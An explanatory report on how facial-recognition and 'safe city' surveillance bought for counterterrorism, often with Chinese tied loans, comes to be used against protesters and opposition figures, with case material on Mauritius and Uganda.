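# How AI Surveillance Bought for Counterterrorism Is Turned to Domestic Political Control

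## What is bought and how its purpose can change

AI surveillance for counterterrorism is the use of cameras, recognition software and phone-monitoring tools to find people whom a state suspects of planning or carrying out attacks. Over the past decade many governments have imported such tools, often with a loan from the seller's country. Some of their police and intelligence agencies have then used the tools on protesters, journalists and opposition parties, or have been accused of doing so. Governments and vendors deny most of the accusations, so it matters what kind of evidence supports each one.

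Much of the research concerns Africa. In March 2026 the African Digital Rights Network published a study of 11 countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Their governments had spent at least two billion US dollars on facial recognition and car tracking, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). In CIVICUS's April 2026 interview *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi says the buyers gave crime prevention, counterterrorism, modernisation and urban management as their reasons. The declared purpose of a purchase is the reason given for it in a contract, budget, law or official statement. It puts no technical limit on the equipment. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China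 to Developing Countries*, a review of research on the trade, adds that use cannot be inferred from the number of purchases.

### One face, from the camera to the file

The most visible product is the safe city system, which sellers also market as a "smart city". It combines street cameras, recognition software and a police command centre in one package. The command centre houses the servers that bring together camera feeds, databases and alerts, and officers run searches there. According to *Safety and regulating risks* (Roberts, 2023), the second phase of Ghana's system, under a 2018 contract, covered 8,400 cameras, 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a video transmission network, a video analysis system and a backup data centre. A typical purchase is smaller, at 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to the 11-country study as cited in ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes.

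Suppose a woman walks past one of these cameras. Software finds her face in the video and turns it into a template, a string of numbers calculated so that two pictures of the same person give similar numbers. It compares her template with those on a watch list, the set of people or vehicles that the police have told the system to look for. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the highest score exceeds a threshold that the police have set, the system raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop her.

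If no score clears the threshold, she catches her bus and never learns that anything happened. The policy of the deployer (the state body that buys and runs the system) determines what stays on the server. The Metropolitan Police, in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), promises that its system in London immediately and permanently deletes the biometrics of people who don't match. Another deployer could keep every face with its time and place, and so have a record of where she goes.

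Lowering the threshold for a match catches more suspects but also produces more false alerts. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reports a test of a commercial product on video of London and Cardiff streets that 401 recruited people had walked through. At a threshold that some police have used in the field, the software recognised people on the watch list 89% of the times they walked past. False alerts grow in proportion to the size of the list, so the testers expect one for about every 5,700 times someone not on the list walks past when it holds 18,000 faces, and one for every 57,000 when it holds 1,800. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 raised recognition to 94% and multiplied false alerts by seven.

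Those false-alert rates are uncertain because the figures for threshold 55 are based on only seven false alerts, from three people. The evidence of bias is stronger at lower thresholds. At threshold 40, against a list of 180,000, Black women set off a false alert on 10% of passages and white women on 0.24%. A police force that lowers its threshold to catch more suspects is therefore also choosing which people will be wrongly flagged most often.

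All of this is live facial recognition, which compares every passing face with a watch list. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes a still from a street camera, a phone or a member of the public after the event and searches a store of known faces. The Metropolitan Police uses custody photographs for this, and a person reviews any match. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 4.6 million faces scanned live in England and Wales in 2024 and 252,798 retrospective searches. British forces normally have to tell the public when they run live recognition, but a retrospective search is done at a desk, and the person in the photograph has no way of noticing it.

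The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, sorts the surveillance tools on sale to African governments into five types: safe city systems, biometric identity systems, mobile interception, internet interception and social-media monitoring. Number-plate recognition, which usually comes with a safe city system, identifies a car's registered owner and, with several cameras, its route. Phone interception shows what cameras cannot, such as who talks to whom and where a handset spends the night. Social-media monitoring reveals people's opinions and plans. *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, a 2026 opinion piece in African Arguments, argues that the change that matters is in retrieval. Many states already held scattered files on their citizens, and software can now join a face, a number plate, a transaction history and a list of contacts in seconds.

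### Why a known opponent is easier to find than an unknown attacker

Live facial recognition has difficulty finding terrorists, even when the software is good, because they are so rare among passers-by that a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. The numbers in this example are invented but close to those the National Physical Laboratory measured. A city's cameras scan passing faces a million times a day, and five of those scans are of suspects on the watch list. The software detects 90% of listed people and raises one false alert per 10,000 scans of anyone else. On an average day, the command centre receives 4.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of alerts are correct.

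London's Metropolitan Police have published far better figures. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. This is partly because the error rate was much lower than the illustration assumes, with only ten false alerts from a little over three million faces scanned, or about one in 300,000. Matches were also more common, at roughly one for every 1,500 faces, compared with one suspect per 200,000 in the illustration, because the police list includes people wanted for ordinary crimes and the force sends its cameras to high-crime areas.

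Location alone can change what live facial recognition produces. The Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, a south London district chosen for its high crime. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* counts more than 170 arrests. The British Transport Police tried the technology at busy London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's account, reports over 330,000 faces scanned and one alert, which was false. The error rates were similar, and the results differed because of who walked past the cameras.

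Police could also use the same software at a political march, where 500 of the 10,000 people who pass the camera are activists they have put on the list. The table compares this case with the search for five suspects and uses London's lower error rate to check the first result.

| Illustration | Face passages | By listed people | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
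| City-wide search for suspects, one false alert per 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| The same search, one false alert per 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 57% |
| March with listed activists, one false alert per 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 1 | over 99% |

The same system can send officers after the wrong person nearly every time when they are looking for attackers and be right almost every time when they are looking for regular protesters. It doesn't have to be accurate in general to be useful for political work, as long as many of the people it scans are ones officers are looking for.

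The contrast is sharper with retrospective search, which needs no watch list. An analyst picks a face from a photograph of a demonstration and searches for a match. If the software searches a national identity register, the person is almost certainly in it, so there is a correct match to find. A register of millions also contains many lookalikes, and blurred or half-hidden faces make errors more likely. But the software returns a ranked shortlist, and the analyst can check each name against phone locations, number plates and old posts. Some searches will still identify the wrong person. POST links a retrospective system to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in Britain in January 2026.

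Someone who has never come to the attention of the police, or who crossed the border last week, may have no photograph on any list, so a live system will not flag them. An opposition organiser is easier to identify because they have an identity card, a registered phone and car, and hundreds of pictures online. Retrospective search does help counterterrorism investigators after an attack, when they have footage of a face or a vehicle and need a name or a route. Police can use the same procedure to identify people at a protest.

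### How counterterrorism opens the way

Governments can make a reasonable case for buying these systems. Nigeria has fought the Islamist group Boko Haram since 2009, in a conflict that has driven more than two million people from their homes. Even *Security Playbook of Digital Authoritarianism in Nigeria* (Ibezim-Ohaeri, Olufemi and colleagues, 2021), which severely criticises the state's surveillance, cites reports of at least 1,031 Nigerians killed and 390 abducted in June 2021 alone. In March 2025, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chairperson of the African Union Commission, told the Union's Peace and Security Council that AI tools can follow terrorists' movements, pick out suspicious payments and detect signs of radicalisation on social media (Mwale, 2025, *AI and Counter-Terrorism in Africa*). Nigeria's interior minister has argued that joining databases would make border screening fairer, because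 screening had relied too much on officials' subjective judgement.

These arguments have some merit, but they don't address limits on how the technology is used. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but Mwale points out that it does not bind member states and contains no safeguards for the use of AI in counterterrorism. Whether the cameras reduce violence at all is also disputed, and the evidence is thin.

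Counterterrorism also changes the legal conditions under which an agency buys and uses a tool. States have never agreed on an international definition of terrorism. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, regards this as the root of the problem in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (2023), because each state can define the term to suit itself. A government may also need little procedure to label a group terrorist. Statewatch, a civil-liberties organisation, notes that Nigeria's executive designates terrorist groups by its own decision, without an open court hearing, although a 2022 law exempts peaceful protest.

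The second advantage for the agencies is secrecy. A ministry that buys traffic cameras would normally have to publish a tender, but one that buys them for security can often refuse. Wakabi told CIVICUS that parliaments and the public rarely know how the systems work, where the data are stored or who can see them. The third advantage is the national-security exemption, a clause that frees agencies from data-protection or disclosure rules. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the bodies with the most power to misuse the data. Its limits on handling, keeping and transferring biometric data don't apply to intelligence, national security or law enforcement, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries.

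Governments can also point to United Nations requirements. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396* (2017) dealt with foreign fighters who were returning or moving on from the war in Iraq and Syria. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so its decisions bind every member state. States must make airlines hand over passenger information and must develop the means to analyse booking records. They must keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists for police, border guards, customs, the military and intelligence agencies. They must also build systems to collect biometric data, which may include facial recognition. According to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American delegate welcomed the fact that all countries, "not just a few", would now develop these capabilities.

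The resolution's paragraphs on watch lists and biometrics do not mention safe city systems, and each obligation comes with a reference to human rights law. A government that cites the resolution to justify citywide face recognition is reading more into it than it says. But the references to human rights law are general, and the paragraphs set no limit on how long a state may keep the data and require no independent check on who goes on a list. Ní Aoláin accepts that the fighters posed a serious threat. She objects that the Council answered a specific regional problem with a worldwide order to collect biometric data, and that the UN then put its main effort into helping states collect it rather than agreeing on rules.

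### Six points at which the purpose can change

Once a safe city system is running, its use can shift away from the declared purpose without any new cameras. This can happen at six points, most of which involve a decision that an official can make in private.

The watch list is the easiest part to alter, since a new entry needs only a photograph and a reason. Democracies widen their lists too. London's includes people wanted by the police or courts, but also some offenders who are not wanted, such as a registered sex offender being checked for compliance with a court order. This may be justified, and the policy is published. Where the criteria are secret, the public cannot tell whether the people being added are terrorists or local officials of an opposition party.

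Linking databases changes what a match can reveal. British police ran facial-recognition searches on their custody photographs and also on the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people, most of whom supplied them only to get a passport. ADF Magazine describes African systems that can check camera footage against identity registers, driving licences and telephone records. Statewatch reports that Nigerian ministers opened an office for processing air-passenger data in May 2024, with a link to Interpol's databases. The office later became part of a larger complex that also houses the immigration service's data centre and a centre for monitoring the borders with cameras, drones and sensors.

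How a surveillance system is used also depends on how many people may search it. Flock Safety, an American company, runs number-plate cameras in over 6,000 US cities, and officers must log a reason for each search of the data. Sania and colleagues found that the reasons are often so vague that an audit can't detect abuse, such as an officer looking up a neighbour out of curiosity.

How long a facial recognition system keeps its data determines how far back police can search. If it deletes unmatched faces at once, police can find only people who were already on the watchlist when they passed a camera. If it keeps them for a year, an officer can pick out someone at a protest this week and trace their movements over the previous twelve months. Ní Aoláin makes this objection to airline booking data, arguing that a long retention period turns a watchlist check for one flight into a lasting record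 of a person's behaviour.

A government can change whom a surveillance system targets by changing who legally counts as a terrorist, without changing the software or the staff. Once Nigeria designated the Indigenous People of Biafra, a separatist movement, as a terrorist organisation, officials could lawfully use on its members any tool they could use on terrorists. Ibezim-Ohaeri and colleagues describe the separatist campaign in the south-east as predominantly non-violent. Nigeria's government disagrees and has brought terrorism charges against the movement's leader.

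When data is transferred to another agency, the people who made the original promises about it no longer control how it is used. Sania and colleagues describe informal arrangements through which US federal agencies obtain number-plate data that state laws would otherwise keep from them. Sometimes no one consents to the transfer. After coalition forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, the Taliban obtained personal data on many Afghans, along with biometric devices that American troops had left behind.

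### Mission creep and pretext

Mission creep and pretext can lead to the same misuse. In mission creep, a tool spreads from its declared purpose to others without a new legal decision. The government meant what it declared but later found the system convenient for something else. With a pretext, the buyer declared one purpose but intended political use from the start.

Ní Aoláin has described both creep and pretext. According to UNOG Newsroom's *Misuse Of Technologies In Counter-terrorism Measures*, she spoke of a "slippage" from exceptional use to regular use for all kinds of purposes. Her own report gives an example of creep that had little to do with dissent. During the pandemic, states used biometric systems they had built for counterterrorism to manage public health. UN News' *Counter-terrorism 'rhetoric' used to justify rise of surveillance technology* quotes her on another occasion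 calling counterterrorism the "foil, muse and cover" for high-risk technologies, and "cover" comes close to an accusation of pretext.

A government's intent in buying surveillance technology is hard to prove, so researchers look for signs of it. Wakabi notes that Senegal and Zambia have spent heavily on surveillance although they face relatively little terrorism, and that authorities in Mozambique have reportedly placed cameras in areas of strong opposition support. Ibezim-Ohaeri and colleagues write that surveillance purchases in Nigeria peak when the country prepares for elections and rival politicians want to know what their opponents are planning.

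These signs are some evidence, but each has an innocent explanation. Low terrorism suggests that a government didn't buy its cameras for counterterrorism, but it may have bought them to deal with crime and traffic, as many governments said they did. Opposition parties often do best in large cities, which is where any police force would put cameras first. Nigerian elections bring violence as well as espionage. The evidence would be much stronger if a study compared camera locations with crime figures and found that opposition districts had more cameras than their crime rates explain.

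The misuse of Sfera, Moscow's system for paying metro fares by face, is well documented, but it is still hard to tell whether the security services took over a sincere project or wanted the system from the beginning. The city introduced Sfera as a modern convenience and linked it to passport records and other databases. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, the authorities had detained 141 residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera. Some people who had protested in the past reported being arrested just before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

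The distinction between creep and pretext matters most for remedies. If the problem is creep, rules at the six points can work, because at least part of the government wants the system to stay within its purpose. For example, a court might have to approve watch-list entries, or the software might delete unmatched faces after a day. Such rules do much less against a pretext, because the people who would write and enforce them intended the misuse. Any restraint then has to come from someone the buyer doesn't control, such as an independent court, a lender or the exporting state. Many cases will involve both. An interior ministry may want cameras to catch kidnappers, while an intelligence service that will have access to the same command centre has had the opposition in mind from the start.

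## What budgets, loans and contracts show

Purchase records are the least disputed evidence about surveillance technology. A government that denies spying on its opponents will usually admit that it bought cameras, and a loan agreement or audit report can show what it bought, from whom and at what price. These records also show how tightly the terms of sale tie the government to one supplier, which affects whether anyone outside the government can restrain it.

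### Adding up the spending

The fullest count is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, an 11-country study by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies. The network includes activists as well as academics, and the Open Society Foundation funded the study (Biometric Update, *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*). Ozibo (2026) lists the study's figures by country in *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*. The last column of the table divides cost by the number of cameras.

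| Country | Cost (US$ million) | Smart cameras | Cost per camera (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not known | – |
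| Algeria | not known | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | not known | 849 | – |

The costs in the table add up to $1.93 billion, slightly less than the "at least $2 billion" in the study's publicity and the $2.1 billion in Ozibo's headline. The true figure is probably higher than any of these. A footnote in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) gives four reasons: states often keep surveillance spending secret, nine countries' accounts were incomplete, two countries had no figures, and the study did not cover Africa's 44 other states.

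The study also leaves out phone interception, spyware and social-media monitoring. An earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies, which included them, put Nigeria's spending on surveillance technology at $12 per citizen, compared with about $2 per citizen for the $470 million in the new study. The two studies cover different years, but the gap suggests that cameras account for only a small part of Nigeria's surveillance spending.

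Some of the figures err in the other direction. The $456 million for Mauritius is the sum of two 20-year leases, for $410 million and $46 million, listed in *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project* by AidData, an American research lab that tracks Chinese development finance. Mauritius has therefore promised this money rather than spent it, and on the lease's schedule the first seven years cost about $150 million. For Zambia, AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project* also mentions a $78.6 million loan from Citibank's British branch. Together the loans come to $257 million, above the study's $210 million.

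The apparent cost per camera is 35 times as high in Senegal as in Egypt, evidently because the figures cover different things. One country's may include radios, command centres and years of service, while another's may cover little more than equipment. The totals are enough to show that governments have committed billions, but they are a poor basis for ranking countries. Although Nigeria has the largest total, Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, has committed roughly $350 per person.

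Counts of buyers vary for similar reasons. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine African countries that use Chinese smart city surveillance, while Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, finds sixteen governments using Huawei's surveillance technology. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa*, cites a count of at least 26, which includes planned and stalled projects.

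### How a tied loan works

The researchers described a typical deal to Semafor for *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, might lend a government $250 million, which the government has to spend on cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. This is a tied loan, which the borrower must spend on suppliers from the lender's country. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 1* describes a similar real deal in the Philippines, with a plan for about 12,000 cameras and command centres linking the police, fire and prison services.

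In an ordinary purchase, a ministry decides what it needs, invites bids and pays the winner from its budget. A tied loan comes with a supplier, so a ministry that chooses a cheaper bid from elsewhere loses the loan. In Mauritius, Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid in 2015 and won the contract in December 2017. The country's national auditors listed the direct award of the police lease as a procurement lapse in a report quoted by the blogger rchand00 (2021).

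Finance can also revive a deal that scrutiny has stopped. In Zambia, critics of a safe city contract with ZTE argued that other bidders had offered lower prices. The home affairs ministry cancelled the contract in September 2013 over accusations of corruption and referred the matter to the anti-corruption commission. The project returned in 2016 with a loan to pay for it.

Governments have both financial and political reasons to buy these systems. Eximbank lent Mauritius $73.7 million at a fixed 2% interest over 20 years, with no repayments for the first seven. AidData calculates that these terms were worth about as much to the borrower as a gift of 56% of the loan. According to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), African leaders keep buying from China because the equipment is available, the finance is affordable, and they hope it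 will fill gaps in infrastructure and security. Jili's *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (2026) argues that a camera system also lets a government quickly show voters that it is doing something after an attack, whereas police reform takes longer and costs more.

In Mauritius, the police lease their surveillance system from Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company that borrowed the money for it and hired Huawei. Taxpayers fund the leases, and because the government guarantees the company's debt, they would also have to cover the loan if the company defaulted. The loan is less than a sixth of the value of the leases. The leases are secret, so outsiders cannot establish what the rest of the money pays for.

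### How the buyer comes to depend on the seller

Mauritius is due to make its final loan repayment in March 2038, more than 20 years after the 2017 decision that led to the debt, and its leases run for about as long. The main annual lease fee rises from $16.6 million to $21.6 million after seven years, when the loan's grace period also ends, so the increase may simply pass on the cost of repayment.

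Maintenance also ties the buyer to the seller, because the police cannot keep the system running by themselves. Wakabi told CIVICUS that Chinese companies usually sell the cameras, software, analytics, training and technical support together, and that buyers then rely on outside vendors for management and upgrades. Manufacturers also discontinue products. In Mauritius, one cause of delay was an "End of Supply" problem with the communications equipment, meaning that its maker no longer sold it. The problem arose near the start of a 20-year lease, before the police had a complete system.

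Technical formats also make it harder to leave a supplier, though there is less public evidence about them because governments seldom release the technical annexes. Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* lists Huawei servers, Huawei storage and a Huawei video platform behind the 4,000 cameras. Cameras are fairly easy to replace, but the archive and the recognition software are harder. One company's software generally cannot read face templates made by another's. To switch, the police would need the original photographs of everyone on their watch lists and would have to reprocess them. This is possible, but they would need access to their own data and someone who understood the old system.

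A contract to service a command centre can place the vendor's engineers in the room where officers run searches. The engineers may see which faces officers search for, and officers may ask them for help with more than repairs. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

Dependence has limits, however. Mauritius financed an earlier system of street cameras and police radios with a 2005 loan from China's commerce ministry, and AidData records that the later project went to a different contractor, Huawei. In this case, at least, the country could change vendors while continuing to borrow from China.

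### The contract the auditor could not read

Mauritius also has the best-documented case of contract secrecy. Its constitution gives the Director of Audit access to all books and records relating to the public accounts. When the National Audit Office asked for the two leases, the police refused, citing mutual non-disclosure clauses, and the auditors saw only extracts. The Audit Office replied that such clauses deprived the Director of public records and that their constitutionality was "questionable". L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021) reported the auditors' complaint and the sums in the leases.

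The police said they were consulting the Attorney-General's Office, but according to Mauritius Times' *Can an ICAC investigation override the constitutional powers of the Director*, the prime minister told parliament that the auditors should have sought legal advice themselves. The newspaper found one of the clauses in an annex to the second lease, under a heading about proprietary information. Companies use such language to protect prices and designs from competitors, but the police used it to keep a contract from the state auditor.

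The leases were between two Mauritian parties, the police and the partly state-owned Mauritius Telecom. Huawei, the Chinese vendor, may have demanded similar terms in its own contract with Mauritius Telecom, but the police agreed to the clauses in the leases and then chose to rely on them.

The secrecy made it unclear who held the footage. The government maintained that the police would operate the cameras and keep the data. In a court case, police officers testified that Mauritius Telecom held it. The company quickly responded that the data was at the Government Online Centre, a public body under the technology ministry. A citizen who wanted to know who had looked at footage of a protest would first have had to find out which of the three organisations to ask.

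### Whether dependence restrains abuse

A vendor that services a command centre could withdraw its engineers, refuse updates or threaten not to supply the next phase if the police used the system against the opposition. Sellers of phone-hacking tools have occasionally cut off a customer, but there is no well-known case of a safe city vendor doing so over political misuse. The financing also gives reason to doubt that one would. Export credit of this kind normally pays the supplier as work proceeds and leaves the buyer in debt to the bank. By the end of 2019 Mauritius Telecom had drawn 80% of its loan. More than a year later, the police had smart cameras at only 756 of 2,000 planned video sites. Servers and radios come early in such a project, so spending needn't match camera installation, but the lender had already paid out most of the money it could have held back.

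A vendor's commercial reasons for keeping quiet are stronger. Safe city systems grow in phases, and a company that criticises its customer endangers the next contract. The China Global South Project says Cameroon started with 70 Huawei cameras in 2014 and expanded in stages, with some sources putting the government's eventual target at 24,000. Jili points out that a government can buy such tools on permissible grounds and also use them to monitor protests and reward vendors with links to China. A non-disclosure clause also gives the company a legal excuse for silence. All of this is evidence of motive, but a researcher would need internal messages or a witness from the company to show that a vendor knew of abuse and hid it.

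The best-supported effect of these loans and contracts is that they make a surveillance system expensive to abandon. Zambia could cancel its project in 2013 because it had not yet built it. A new government in Mauritius that dismantled the finished system there would still owe the fees and the debt. But nothing in the known terms requires the police to run face searches, so a reforming minister could switch off facial recognition, shorten the storage period and keep the cameras for traffic without missing a payment.

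Tajikistan borrowed $20.9 million from Eximbank towards a $22 million system of 855 cameras, according to AidData, and expected to repay the loan from the traffic fines that the cameras generated. If officials switch the cameras off, the state loses the income that services the debt. A loan like this gives a finance ministry a reason to defend the system even if nobody there has any interest in politics.

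Dependence therefore helps explain why the equipment stays in place when a new official takes over, and why an auditor or a member of parliament finds it hard to learn what it does. It does little to explain why an official decides to track an opponent.

### Suppliers outside China

Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the study. The researchers found that South Korea and Russia had each supplied three of the countries, the United Arab Emirates two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan one each. These figures are numbers of countries supplied, so a small sale counts as much as a national network. Wakabi says Chinese companies are the main suppliers and financiers. The records also include Western financing, such as Citibank's loan to Zambia.

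The choice of technology also affects which suppliers appear. The study, subtitled *Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries*, deals with cameras in public places, a market in which Chinese companies are strong. A study of phone-hacking tools would give much more space to Israeli and European firms. Jili argues that many governments see American warnings about Chinese equipment as selective, because Western companies and security agencies have long been part of the same trade. Jili's example is Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

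*The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) found that some of the worry about Chinese systems came from documented abuse and some from untested assumptions. This is a reason for caution with purchase records, because a long list of Chinese contracts can look like proof of a Chinese plan. The contracts show that China's banks and companies offer a convenient package and that buyers wanted it. Zambia wanted it enough to return to a project it had cancelled.

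### What a contract cannot prove

A signed contract does not prove that a system works. In its account of the Mauritius project, Huawei promises "accelerated launch and zero-risk delivery". The project was due for completion in June 2019, but in January 2021 only one of seven sub-command centres was in service. Some cameras had serial numbers that did not match the technical specifications. Anyone relying on the contract's camera count at that point would have greatly overestimated what the police could see.

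A contract also cannot show that a working system makes people safer. The researchers who studied 11 countries looked in court records and found few prosecutions that relied on surveillance footage. They found no fall in terrorism or serious crime that they could attribute to the cameras. Court records can understate the cameras' effect, because police can use a camera to find a suspect and then prosecute with other evidence, and a crime that cameras deter never reaches a court. But governments that have had these systems for five to ten years could have measured the effect themselves, and the lack of convincing results counts against their claims.

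Purchase records are better evidence of what a system can do than of how it has been used. Huawei's list for Mauritius includes 300 number-plate recognition checkpoints and storage for 30 days of video. A police force with that equipment could search a month of footage after a march. Search logs, witnesses or court testimony would be needed to show whether it has done so.

The stated purposes are often too broad to rule out political use. Guinea's loan for cameras at 324 sites in eight cities is meant to improve public security, emergency response, urban planning and governance. The Philippine interior ministry expected its system to support "public order, safety, and security" and planned to place cameras where crime, traffic, floods and fires were common. Mauritius's stated aim was public safety and security. None of these descriptions mentions terrorism. When ministers later defend such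 a system as a counterterrorism tool, they are giving it a narrower purpose than the project documents do. An officer who uses it to watch a demonstration can plausibly claim to be protecting public order, and so using it as the government intended.

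## Case report on Uganda

Uganda is a useful test because some of its officials have described on the record how they used their cameras. After protests in November 2020, a police spokesman told reporters which tools his detectives were using to find participants. Other evidence comes from a newspaper investigation, a leaked police report and the official record of two sittings of Parliament. These sources support different claims, which later accounts have often merged.

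### From parking fees to murders

Two small projects came before the large contract. In July 2014 Huawei gave Kampala's city authority equipment worth $750,000, and Yoweri Museveni, president since 1986, received it in person. New Vision's *KCCA receives multi-media tracking system* (2014) calls it a tracking system, but Daily Monitor's *KCCA gets 1.9billion equipment to track lawlessness on Kampala streets* uses the word "trunking", a term for shared radio networks, so the gift may have included some radios. The authority's spokesman said it would help catch illegal street vendors, illegally parked cars and taxis with unpaid fees.

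The police began a camera project in 2013, during a series of murders of Muslim clerics. It stalled for lack of money, and by 2017 it had only a few cameras in the city centre, according to The Observer's *Museveni directs ministries on CCTV cameras*. In March that year, gunmen on motorcycles shot dead Andrew Felix Kaweesi, an assistant inspector general of police, along with his bodyguard and driver. Museveni ordered cameras for all major towns and highways. In his statement, quoted in New Vision's *Kaweesi murder*, he named earlier victims of motorcycle gunmen, including the prosecutor Joan Kagezi and several sheikhs.

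Gunmen then killed a member of parliament and another police commander. In September 2018 the government asked Parliament to approve a loan for a $126.2 million network, with Huawei as the contractor. Nile Post's *Gov't seeks to borrow 104 million dollars from Standard Chartered Bank* (2018) reports that the first phase would cover greater Kampala and the second the rest of the country.

Terrorism played only a small part in the case for the purchase. In a June 2018 speech on security, Museveni said that the army had defeated the rebels of the north and west and that almost everything needed to defeat terrorism in rural areas was in place (Parliament of Uganda, 2018). He said crime remained a problem and called cameras the "master blow" against criminals. Ministers defending the loan in April 2019 also talked about crime, including cases in which cameras had helped trace people who damaged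 MPs' cars. The clerics' murders are the closest link to terrorism, because officials blamed some of them on the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamist rebel group based in Congo.

The financing also differed from the Chinese tied loans common elsewhere. A group of lenders led by Standard Chartered, a British bank, offered $104 million over 12 years at what the finance minister said was 5% interest. He told MPs that development lenders would not support a project of this kind. According to the published debate (Parliament of Uganda, 2019), the committee that examined the loan could confirm that it met only half of the usual borrowing guidelines, because most of the documents were classified. The committee still recommended approving the loan, along with a law to regulate the cameras. One member of the ruling party said that because police misused their patrols, he feared they would misuse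 the cameras too. Mario Obiga Kania, the junior interior minister, responded to such worries by saying that this was not "Big Brother" targeting people. MPs approved the loan the same day.

### The warnings of 2019

*Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* (The Irish Times) reports that camera installation around the city was about 85% complete by August 2019, and that police confirmed both the contract with Huawei and the use of facial recognition. An election was due in early 2021. Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of the largest opposition party, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. A spokesman for Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and MP known as Bobi Wine, said the cameras were for hunting down political opponents,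 according to an Associated Press report in CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*.

Opposition leaders also said that the police were too corrupt and overworked to identify criminals from the footage. Police could still use it to track activists, because finding someone whose identity they already know is easier than identifying an unknown suspect.

Within days of Kaweesi's death, the Ugandan digital-rights group Unwanted Witness objected to the cameras in *President Museveni’s directive to roll out SPY cameras without an enabling law* (2017). It said that Uganda had bought spyware, including FinFisher, since 2013 and used it on journalists, activists and opposition politicians.

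### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 14 August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees, besides installing equipment, had helped a Ugandan police cyber-surveillance unit get into a WhatsApp group belonging to Bobi Wine. The authorities then used what they learned to disrupt concerts they feared would become political rallies. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, so an intruder normally has to get into a phone or an account to read them. NDTV carried an analysis quoting a Ugandan officer on the Huawei employees' help.

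DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) summarises the companion finding on Zambia, that Huawei technicians helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and that police then tracked and arrested them.

The Journal claimed less than many retellings suggest. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019) notes that the reporters found no collusion with the Chinese government and no sign that Huawei as a company knew. They did find that a Chinese embassy official had accompanied Ugandan officials to Huawei's headquarters. Ugandan security officers had also gone to Algiers in 2017 to study a surveillance system, and one told the Journal that they discussed hacking opposition figures "who can threaten national security".

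Uganda, Zambia and Huawei all denied the allegations. SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*, an Agence France-Presse report, quotes Museveni's spokesman asking, "Why spy on Bobi Wine?" This was a weak reply because Wine was preparing to run against Museveni. Zambia's government spokeswoman called the Journal's article malicious. Huawei called the allegations unfounded and said its code of conduct forbids any activity that compromises clients' data or private life. The code is poor evidence of what individual engineers did. But the Journal had not accused Huawei's management, so the company's leaders could have been sincere even if the report was right.

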